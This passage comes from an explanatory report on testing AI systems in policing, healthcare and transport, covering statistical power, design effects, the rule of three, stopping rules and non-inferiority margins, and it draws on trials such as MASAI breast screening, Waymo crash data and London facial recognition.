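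Randomising days avoids comparing different neighbourhoods, but the effect of one day's patrol may last into the next. Mohler and colleagues accept that their design does not guarantee independent days. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues checked the eight hours after each marked-car patrol and found no sign that property crime had just been postponed until the car left. Property crime was lower in those hours, as it was during the patrols, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

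Some systems only make sense for a whole office or town. Indiana could not have tested call centres on every second applicant while closing the offices the others would have used. A camera that deters thieves affects everyone on the street, so randomising the names on its watchlist cannot measure its effect on crime.

Analysts should compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, even if some people did not use the system. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they could. Comparing only the families whose scores were consulted with the comparison group would undo the randomisation, because workers may have opened the score more often for worrying cases. Keeping every family in its original group, known as an intention-to-treat analysis, measures the effect of making the system available to people who will sometimes ignore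 it, which is usually what an agency deciding on expansion needs to know.

### Withholding a system from the comparison group

A randomized trial deliberately withholds a possibly useful system from some people. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the difference between the groups was about six children in every 100 who went to hospital with an injury and might not have if their social workers had seen a score. A critic could say that the county hid a tool that would have protected those children.

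When the trial began, the county did not know whether using the score would be better for children. Experts disagreed about such scores, and many feared that they would repeat the biases in past decisions. Families in the comparison group still got the service that every family had received before. Without a trial, the county would have had to give the score to everyone or to no one without knowing which was better. In Indiana, the families who did not get the new system fared better than those who did.

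This reply is weaker when good evidence already exists, when results during the trial begin to show a clear benefit, or when the comparison group would receive less than the usual service. Mohler and colleagues ruled out a comparison with no policing, partly for ethical reasons, and gave both groups of days the same kind of patrol.

An agency often cannot give a system to everyone at once, so some people have to wait anyway. London's police, for example, cannot put cameras in every high-crime area on the same day. They could randomly order the areas where councils had agreed to host cameras. This would not change the average wait across those areas, as long as the cameras went up at the same pace. Until the last area received its cameras, the police could compare crime in the areas that had them with crime in the areas still waiting.

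## How many cases a trial needs

Even a well-designed comparison gives an unreliable answer if the trial is too small. When the outcome is rare, luck can make either group look better and easily hide a real benefit. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

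### The sample-size formula

Suppose a trial has *n* patients in each of two groups, and treatment fails in a proportion *p*₁ of patients without the system and *p*₂ with it. If researchers could run the trial many times, the difference they measured would vary around the true difference, *p*₁ − *p*₂. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

SE = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

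By the usual 5 per cent standard, a measured difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would fall short by bad luck. For 80 per cent of them to succeed, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

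*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failed in about 2.0 per cent of patients without the tool. The table shows how many patients a trial would need in each group to detect various reductions in that rate.

| Failure rate with the tool | Failures prevented per 1,000 patients | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 10 | 2,300 |
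| 1.5% | 5 | 10,800 |
| 1.6% | 4 | 17,000 |
| 1.8% | 2 | 73,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. This makes cheap software hard to test, since even a small effect can be worth paying for. AI Consult's model cost 4 cents per patient, so if it prevented two failures per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost about $20 in model fees. Many clinics would pay that, but proving the benefit would take a trial of nearly 150,000 people.

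The researchers planned for the top row, optimistically assuming that the failure rate would halve. Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the trial's limited precision to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate of 2.0 per cent was exactly the rate in their plan.

### Why 103 clinicians matter more than 9,691 patients

The formula assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others. That was not true in Kenya, because the trial randomised clinical officers and each officer saw about 90 of the patients. Some officers are more careful than others, so patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in results that lies between officers. With *m* patients per officer, a trial needs more patients than the formula suggests by a factor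 called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056, since 1 + 89 × 0.0056 = 1.5. Even if differences between officers account for less than 1 per cent of the variation, then, the trial needs 50 per cent more patients than it would if patients were independent. The assumption seems to have been about right, because the confidence interval for the main result is roughly a fifth wider than it would be for independent patients, which corresponds to a design effect of about 1.4.

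Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. The table compares two ways of doubling the trial, using the same ICC.

| Officers | Patients per officer | Total patients | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 90 | 9,270 | 6,200 |
| 103 | 180 | 18,540 | 9,300 |
| 206 | 90 | 18,540 | 12,400 |
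| 103 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 18,400 |

Doubling the number of officers doubles the information, but doubling the number of patients per officer increases it by only half. Extra patients improve the measurement of the officers already in the trial but give no information about how other officers would have done. With 103 officers, the trial could never have provided more information than 18,400 independent patients would, or 9,200 in each group. Detecting a fall to 1.6 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 17,000 independent patients in each group, so adding patients alone could not have been enough. The trial would have needed about 580 officers with 90 patients each.

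A hospital that installs a system on one ward and compares that ward with another may record thousands of patients, but it has only two wards to compare. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the system from other differences between the wards.

### Too few crimes in Philadelphia

Police trials often have too few events because the areas they study are so small. In Philadelphia's predictive policing experiment, the software chose three 500-foot squares in each district for every eight-hour shift. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) report in *Was the pope to blame?* that at least one property crime occurred in these squares on 3.3 per cent of shifts in the comparison districts and 1.3 per cent in the districts that sent a marked car. That is a 60 per cent reduction, compared with 31 per cent when the surrounding streets are included.

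The fall was not statistically significant. Each group had five districts for 90 days, or 450 shifts, so the percentages represent six shifts with a crime in the marked-car districts and 15 in the other group. Taylor and Ratcliffe consider the patrols a practical success despite the lack of statistical significance, which is a generous reading of such small numbers. If crimes had occurred on just four more shifts in the marked-car districts, the fall would have been 33 per cent.

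The pope in the title is Francis, whose visit in September 2015 took up so much police time that the property crime phase could not be extended. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated whether more time, or some other change, would have given the trial enough power to detect a 60 per cent fall in crime. They used a standard formula and a simulation based on the trial's data, testing only for a reduction in both cases.

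| Version of the trial | Power by the formula | Power by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As it ran | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as many days | 14% | 24% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
| Areas five times larger | 36% | Over 99% |
| Areas 15 times larger | 85% | Over 99% |

The two methods give considerably different results, but by either one the trial was likely to miss even a fall of 60 per cent. Running it for longer would hardly have helped, because the extra days would have come from the same ten districts. The formula's results imply a design effect of about 13, so the 450 shifts in each group gave only about as much information as 35 independent ones. The simulation is weaker evidence on this point because it represented a longer trial by using the same 90 days twice, which could not have shown a gain from new data.

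Larger areas are the most promising change, although their advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that crime rises in proportion to area, but the software had already picked the squares with the highest predicted crime. It also assumes one car would be just as effective over 15 times as much ground. A weaker effect can still be easier to detect when there are more crimes to prevent. In the simulation, a trial with areas five times larger had 84 per cent power to detect a fall of only 35 per cent. But the extra patrols would affect many more residents, and Taylor and Ratcliffe think police should weigh that against any reduction in crime.

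A police force can run this kind of simulation on its past crime records before a trial begins. If the simulated trial usually misses an effect the force would care about, the force should redesign or cancel the trial. Shreveport's trial had a similar weakness. The RAND researchers who evaluated it said crime would have had to fall by 30 per cent for them to detect the effect.

### When a trial finds no significant effect

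A small trial is likely to find "no significant effect" even when a system works, though people often read that result as "no effect". Suppose AI Consult lowers the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, which is close to the trial's adjusted estimate. Allowing for the design effect, a trial of that size would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement.

How much such a result should change an agency's mind depends on the power of the trial. Imagine an agency that is 50 per cent confident that a tool has this effect and otherwise thinks it has none. If the tool does nothing, 95 per cent of trials will find no significant effect. If it works, 20 per cent of trials with 80 per cent power will miss the effect, and so will about 67 per cent of trials as small as Kenya's. After a non-significant result, the agency's confidence should therefore be

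| Power of the trial | Calculation | Confidence that the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 / (20 + 95) | 17% |
| 33% | 67 / (67 + 95) | 41% |

The larger trial gives the agency a good reason to drop the tool, while the smaller one barely moves it.

A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or not, because it shows which effects the trial has made unlikely. In the Kenyan trial, the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A clinic that would buy the tool only if it prevented 20 failures per 1,000 can reasonably reject it on this evidence, but one that needs only three fewer can't tell whether the tool is good enough. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims are too strong because, as they acknowledge in their discussion, the trial could not rule out a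 modest benefit and was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

A trial can finish without a single serious harm and still leave room for a worrying level of risk. Suppose a system seriously harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

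e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if no harm occurs in *n* cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. Any higher risk would have produced at least one harm in more than 95 per cent of trials of that size.

In Kenya, 14 of the 4,693 patients in the tool's group died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of these events. The upper bound is therefore 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, the tool would cause about 64 serious harms per 100,000 patients. Nothing suggests that the real risk is that high, but the trial cannot rule it out. The bound would be higher if the risk were concentrated among the patients of a few officers who trusted the tool too much.

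The bound also depends on the reviewers' judgment. If an officer sends a patient home after a reassuring green mark and the patient later dies, a reviewer may attribute the death to the disease rather than the tool. Comparing the groups avoids this problem but is much less precise. There were 17 deaths and hospital admissions without the tool, and the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool could therefore have nearly doubled the odds of a serious event, which would mean about one extra event for every 290 patients.

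Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no harm. If one patient is harmed, the upper bound on the risk rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the trial needs about 47,000 patients. Few pilots are nearly this large, so an agency usually has to begin wider use with some uncertainty about rare harms and keep counting them as use expands.

### What 270 million miles can show

Driverless cars have been in use long enough to provide an unusually large number of cases. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

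Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The company's rate implies about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. With 180 crashes, the random error in that rate is about 15 per cent either way, so the reduction would still be between about 80 and 85 per cent.

More miles do not remove bias from the comparison, because journeys were not randomly assigned to Waymo or human drivers. Waymo adjusted the human crash rate for where its cars drive, and raised it to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent, so the conclusion does not depend on that adjustment.

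The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

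Even 50 million miles of driving can leave too little data once researchers divide it by city. The rate of reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, based on 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two measures differ, but the earlier Austin result was probably mostly due to chance.

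Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths because they are so rare that 271 million miles are too few for a statistically significant result. Even with no fatal crashes in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one fatal crash per 90 million miles, which is roughly the rate at which people die on American roads.

The total also combines many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warns that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power. Both points are right. Suppose one version drives 10 million miles before the next replaces it. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have about two crashes with serious injuries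 over that distance. A version that was only as safe as human drivers would have a 12 per cent chance of having none, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the version was safer.

### The freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" there. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city but kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

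The 82 per cent figure could not have revealed this problem. It compares crashes only on surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It also counts only crashes that injured someone, and the company says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. When a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, the mile still counts as safe, even though the car could have killed a worker.

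For an unusual situation, the sample size is the number of times the cars have encountered it. Suppose a car encounters a construction closure once in every 100,000 freeway miles. Five million freeway miles would include only 50 closures. Even if the cars handled all 50 correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 per cent under the rule of three.

Cars that run the same software are likely to share its faults, much as patients of one clinical officer are all affected by that officer's habits. If one driverless car enters a road closure, others running the same software may well follow, as happened near Burlingame, whereas one confused human driver's mistake is weak evidence of what the next driver will do. Three driverless cars in one closure are therefore closer to one test of the software than to three.

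Before the November incidents, similar ones in May had led Waymo to pause freeway rides and make changes. It brought the rides back gradually from late July, but the regulator found that the cars still entered construction zones after the changes. Ordinary driving is a slow and dangerous way to check such a fix, because closures are rare and each failure puts workers at risk. Waymo could learn more by staging several hundred varied closures on a test track and counting how often the cars drive in.

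## Rules for stopping, pausing and expanding

The usual sample-size calculation assumes that researchers will test the results once, after the last case. But managers see new figures every month, and they usually want to end the trial and expand the system as soon as the figures look good. If they test the figures every month and stop at the first significant result, a useless system becomes much more likely to pass.

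### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a hospital tries a program that makes no difference to its patients. A single test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference anyway. If the hospital also tests the results halfway through, and stops if they are significant, the chance rises to about 8 per cent. The chance less than doubles because the second test includes all the patients from the first. The table gives the chance for larger numbers of tests, spaced evenly through the trial.

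| Tests during the trial | Chance of finding a difference that does not exist |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

A hospital that kept recruiting patients and repeating the test indefinitely would be certain to get a significant result eventually. The measured difference fluctuates as new patients arrive, and at some point it will be large enough by chance to pass the test.

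The remedy is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance for ending, pausing or expanding a trial. Researchers apply it at interim analyses, which are planned looks at the data before the trial is complete. They have to set the rule first because the data alone don't show how easily luck could have produced them. Two hospitals might each stop after 500 patients with the same results and a *p* value of 0.04. If the first hospital had planned only one test, at that point, a useless program had a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance was 19 per cent at the second hospital if it tested after every 50 patients and would have stopped at any significant result.

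### Boundaries for planned looks

Group-sequential designs allow several tests but make each one stricter, so that the chance of a false finding over the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks, a trial can stop if *p* falls below these values:

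| Share of participants so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The last column comes from requiring the difference at look *k* to exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors.

Pocock's rule tends to end a trial sooner when the system has a large effect, but a trial that runs to the end needs more participants. To keep 80 per cent power, researchers have to plan for 23 per cent more participants than with a single test, compared with 3 per cent more under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. A trial that ended with *p* = 0.03 would fail under Pocock's rule but pass under the O'Brien–Fleming rule.

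Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it. At the first of five planned analyses, Pocock's rule stops the trial only if the measured effect is at least 1.7 times the one the trial was designed to detect. If the true effect is exactly the planned one, the trial can stop there only when chance has inflated the measured effect. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 3.6 times the planned effect at that point, so it hardly ever stops a trial there. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is usually the better choice for an agency that wants to know how large the benefit is as well as whether there is one.

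### Tests that allow a look at any time

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users and monitor it continuously for problems, so a plan with five scheduled checks does not suit them. Some use tests that are valid at any time, meaning the error rate holds however often they check. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed an early form of the method in the 1940s for testing batches of military supplies.

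Suppose half the users of an app receive a new version. If the new version is as reliable as the old one, each crash is equally likely to come from either. If the new version crashes twice as often, two-thirds of the crashes will come from it. The company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3 for each crash of the new version and by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 for each crash of the old one. If the score ever reaches 20, the company withdraws the new version.

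When the two versions are equally reliable, the score stays the same on average, because half of 4/3 plus half of 2/3 is 1. The company is then like a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, because a higher chance would mean an expected profit. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if the company checks after every crash for years.

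If the new version really crashes twice as often, the score reaches 20 after about 55 crashes on average. Because the company can check the score at any time, it needs roughly 80 crashes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the problem, while a single test at a fixed time would need about 54. The guarantee fails if the crashes are not independent, as when one faulty phone crashes a dozen times.

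### Stopping sooner for harm

A trial can require weaker evidence to pause for harm than to stop early for benefit. Researchers might stop early for benefit only if *p* is below 0.001, but pause if the results favour the old method with *p* below 0.05. With five looks at the data, this pausing rule would wrongly pause a harmless system about 7 per cent of the time. That error rate is often acceptable, because a wrong pause delays a useful system by a few weeks, while a missed harm continues and may spread if the system expands. A single case of very serious harm can be enough to pause the trial while somebody investigates.

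Researchers can also stop for futility, when the results so far make it very unlikely that the trial will show a worthwhile benefit. Stopping for futility cannot make a useless system pass, so it needs no stricter threshold to guard against that error. But a rule that stops trials too readily reduces the chance of detecting a real benefit.

Large clinical trials often rely on a data monitoring committee for these decisions, a group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor. The committee sees the results for each group, while the people running the trial do not. If doctors knew that the new treatment was ahead, they might steer their sickest patients towards it or stop recruiting. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor usually makes the final decision. Committee members treat the statistical boundaries as guidance, because a boundary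 on one outcome does not reflect side effects or results from other trials.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which heart drugs improved a surrogate outcome but increased deaths, shows why a trial needs a separate stopping boundary for harm. The original plan tested only whether the drugs saved lives, because few doctors expected them to increase deaths. The monitoring board asked for a boundary for harm as well. In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the drugs, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

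### An interim check in Swedish breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, had separate planned analyses for safety, detection and its main outcome. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software marked suspicious areas and scored the images for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two would read the riskiest. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or the usual one between April 2021 and December 2022.

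The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and a high rate suggests that screening is missing too many cancers. But measuring the rate takes two years of follow-up for each woman, so the researchers needed an earlier check on safety.

The MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening included a safety analysis planned for when 80,000 women had enrolled. According to *Artificial intelligence supported screen reading*, the report of that analysis, the detection rate in the AI group had to exceed 3 cancers per 1,000 women to be acceptable. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

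The floor of 3 cancers per 1,000 women was a weak safeguard. The usual method was finding 5.1 per 1,000, so the AI group could have missed two in five of those cancers and still passed. The check also came late, after three-quarters of the women had enrolled. With 20,000 women in the trial, about 10,000 would have been in the AI group. A method as good as the usual one would have found about 50 cancers among them, with a less than 1 per cent chance of finding 30 or fewer. A check at that point could therefore have caught a disastrous system with little risk of rejecting a good one.

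At this stage, the difference in detection favoured the AI but narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052). As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes, the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

*Screening performance and characteristics* reports that the full trial detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The AI group's figure is 29 per cent higher, with a *p* value of 0.0021 according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. Pocock's rule for two looks would require a value below 0.029, so the earlier look casts little doubt on this finding. Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group, and almost the same number of women were recalled and found not to have cancer, 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

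Detecting more cancers is not necessarily better for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, are a better guide to whether screening is missing dangerous tumours.

### The non-inferiority margin

Because the AI saved so much work, it could be worth using even if it found no more dangerous cancers than the radiologists did. MASAI was therefore a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new system is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20 per cent, so the trial had to show that the rate of interval cancers in the AI group was less than 1.2 times the control group's.

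The control group turned out to have 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the margin allows up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Whether less reading justifies that increase cannot be determined from statistics. That depends on what the radiologists would do with the time saved. A woman whose cancer the screening missed might well choose a smaller margin than a health service short of staff would.

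The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates determines what the researchers can conclude.

| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 1 | AI reduces interval cancers |
| Includes 1 but stays below 1.2 | AI is not worse by more than the margin, and a reduction is unproven |
| Includes 1 and reaches 1.2 or more | The trial has not ruled out an unacceptable increase |
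| Entirely above 1 | AI increases interval cancers, though perhaps by less than the margin |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which puts MASAI in the second row.

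The trial passed narrowly, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above the limit of 1.2.

If the two methods had been exactly equal, with 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 in both groups, the MASAI trial would have had only about a one in four chance of staying within the margin, mainly because it was too small. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have taken about 270,000 women in each group. MASAI passed partly because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group, through either a real benefit or luck.

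### Why "12 per cent fewer" is not a demonstrated reduction

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI. That count is correct, but if AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, therefore goes too far. To detect a true reduction of 12 per cent with 80 per cent power, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group.

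The reductions in more dangerous kinds of interval cancer are also uncertain. Even the largest, in aggressive subtypes (43 cases in the AI group and 59 in the control group), could plausibly be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did improve significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. But this is largely the detection result in another form, because the researchers calculate sensitivity as

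cancers detected / (cancers detected + interval cancers).

If both groups had 93 interval cancers, the AI's sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431 = 78 per cent. Detecting more cancers raises sensitivity even if the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction in interval cancers in a group this size is unlikely to be more than about 37. So most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or never caused symptoms. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more hopeful, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round would be a good test, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group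 if the AI found dangerous ones early.

### What the screening programmes decided

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said many Swedish regions had already begun using AI in screening by the time the final results came out. Programmes elsewhere in Europe had also started. She told Lund University that starting was fairly easy because a clinic mainly had to connect the software to its existing systems.

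The margin limited what the researchers could claim, but some regions evidently started before the final result was known. These early adopters still had a reasonable case. A randomised comparison had shown that detection had not fallen and that the reading work had dropped by almost half, and a region can go back to double reading if it still has enough radiologists. But they were taking a risk on the outcome the trial was designed to measure. They could have limited that risk by promising to review their decision if the final result fell outside the margin.

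Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider adopting the method. Lång told The ASCO Post that later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness studies were still needed, and that favourable results could make a strong case for widespread use. Gommers added that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

Other trial designs can compare cancer detection with fewer women. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI and the radiologists read the same women's images, which removes chance differences between groups. The trial found that one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). But the design cannot show which method would have left fewer interval cancers, because each woman received a single decision based on all the readings.

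### Facial recognition at London's stations

British Transport Police began a six-month trial of live facial recognition at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026. The force said the trial would assess how effective the technology was on the railway, how it affected public safety and whether it was suitable for future use. Biometric Update's *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations* reported that Chris Casey, the chief superintendent in charge, had seen "great results" elsewhere and was confident of achieving similar ones.

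By late June the facial recognition cameras in London's rail trial had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. In August the force extended the trial to November and added cameras in Underground stations. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests from facial recognition.

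The force told a local reporter that it had set a high threshold for a match to reduce the risk of misidentifying people (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Officers at the deployments had made 13 arrests by other means, and crime had fallen during the operations. The force excluded those arrests from the cameras' results and attributed the fall in crime to wider police activity and the presence of more officers. It said it extended the trial to continue assessing the technology in a railway setting (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

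The threshold is probably not the whole explanation. It was 0.64, the same as in a November 2025 immigration enforcement trial at the port of Holyhead, where scanning about 7,500 faces led to two interventions and one arrest. London's Metropolitan Police uses the same algorithm. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the force's threshold is 0.6 and that 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct.

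A more likely reason is that hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past. When a trial produces no correct alerts, the expected number was probably below three, by the rule of three. If the cameras recognised at least half of the people they should have, no more than about six of the 500,000 faces belonged to someone on the list. The force had limited the list to people it wanted itself. Four of the 13 people its officers arrested were wanted by other forces, so the list would not normally have included them.

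The force could check which explanation was right. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) calls for tests at the start of a deployment in which staff on a special watchlist walk past the cameras. If the system recognised most of the staff, the threshold was not the main problem. But the policy's list of results to publish includes the false alert rate but not the recognition rate, so the public cannot judge the force's explanation.

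Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) said the June figures could be "laughable" if they were not so troubling for people's rights. The campaign group argues that putting innocent commuters through identity checks is unfair. Jasleen Chaggar, a policy officer at the group, told Jaffer that the police were treating the public like guinea pigs. These objections would remain even if the cameras had caught robbers, but the lack of results makes the intrusion harder to justify.

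### The expansion across London

The Metropolitan Police announced an expansion of live facial recognition into the West End and Soho in June, citing the arrests and the fall in crime in Croydon. Big Brother Watch wanted the force to stop using the cameras until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

The railway trial's results were not formally binding on that decision, since a separate force ran the trial with a different watchlist, and they do not refute the arrests in Croydon. But they are good evidence that cameras can scan a huge crowd and find nobody if the police choose the wrong watchlist for the place. The West End, with its many visitors, may be more like a railway station than like Croydon's high street. That was a reason to expand one site at a time and to require a minimum number of useful arrests at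 each before moving to the next.

*Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* (Dearden, 2018) describes a deployment in Stratford where observers saw officers stop only one person after a match. Despite the lack of arrests, the force held further trials and adopted the technology permanently in 2020.

### Which pilots published a stopping rule

It is hard to find a police or welfare pilot that published in advance what result would end it. British Transport Police did this only in part. Its policy allows the commander to suspend or end a single deployment, for example if the system is not working correctly, and promises to monitor recorded crime, arrests and charges resulting from alerts, and the number of repeat offenders caught. But the section on these measures sets no target for any of them and does not describe what would happen to the pilot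 if they stayed at zero.

The only number in that section that resembles a limit is a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent or less. Essex Police adopted the same standard from national guidance by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The standard is lenient, and even a system that produced no alerts would meet it.

The Holyhead trial used the same target figure, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, and was large enough to test whether the system met it. With no false alerts among 7,500 faces, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.04 per cent. But a target for false alerts alone is not enough to judge whether to expand the use of the cameras.

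Amsterdam's alderman stopped Smart Check and Anchorage's police turned down Draft One after seeing disappointing results. Neither seems to have had a published threshold for the decision. Both decisions look sensible, but they depended on who was in charge.

Although the technology was new, British Transport Police could have set a limit that was not arbitrary, because it was confident of matching other forces. Croydon's cameras led to 173 arrests from about 470,000 faces. At a tenth of that rate, 100,000 faces would produce nearly four arrests on average, and the chance of none would be about 2.5 per cent. The force could have announced that it would pause after 100,000 faces without an arrest, publish the results of its tests with staff, and resume only with a different watchlist or threshold. It would have reached that point well before the end of June.

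## Why results change between pilot and full use

A pilot can meet all its targets and still poorly predict results in full use, because expansion changes the conditions that produced those results. The system reaches different people, busier staff operate it, managers often remove the checks that made it safe, and the software may change.

### What expansion changes

A system can lose much of its average benefit just by serving a different mix of people. Suppose a warning program prevents ten falls per 1,000 frail patients and one per 1,000 others. On a pilot ward where 80 per cent of patients are frail, it prevents 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 falls per 1,000. Across the whole hospital, where 20 per cent are frail, it prevents 2.8. The hospital could have predicted this drop from separate pilot results for the two groups. Differences that nobody recorded are harder to correct for. For example,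 local habits in ordering tests can make a model like Epic's sepsis predictor less accurate.

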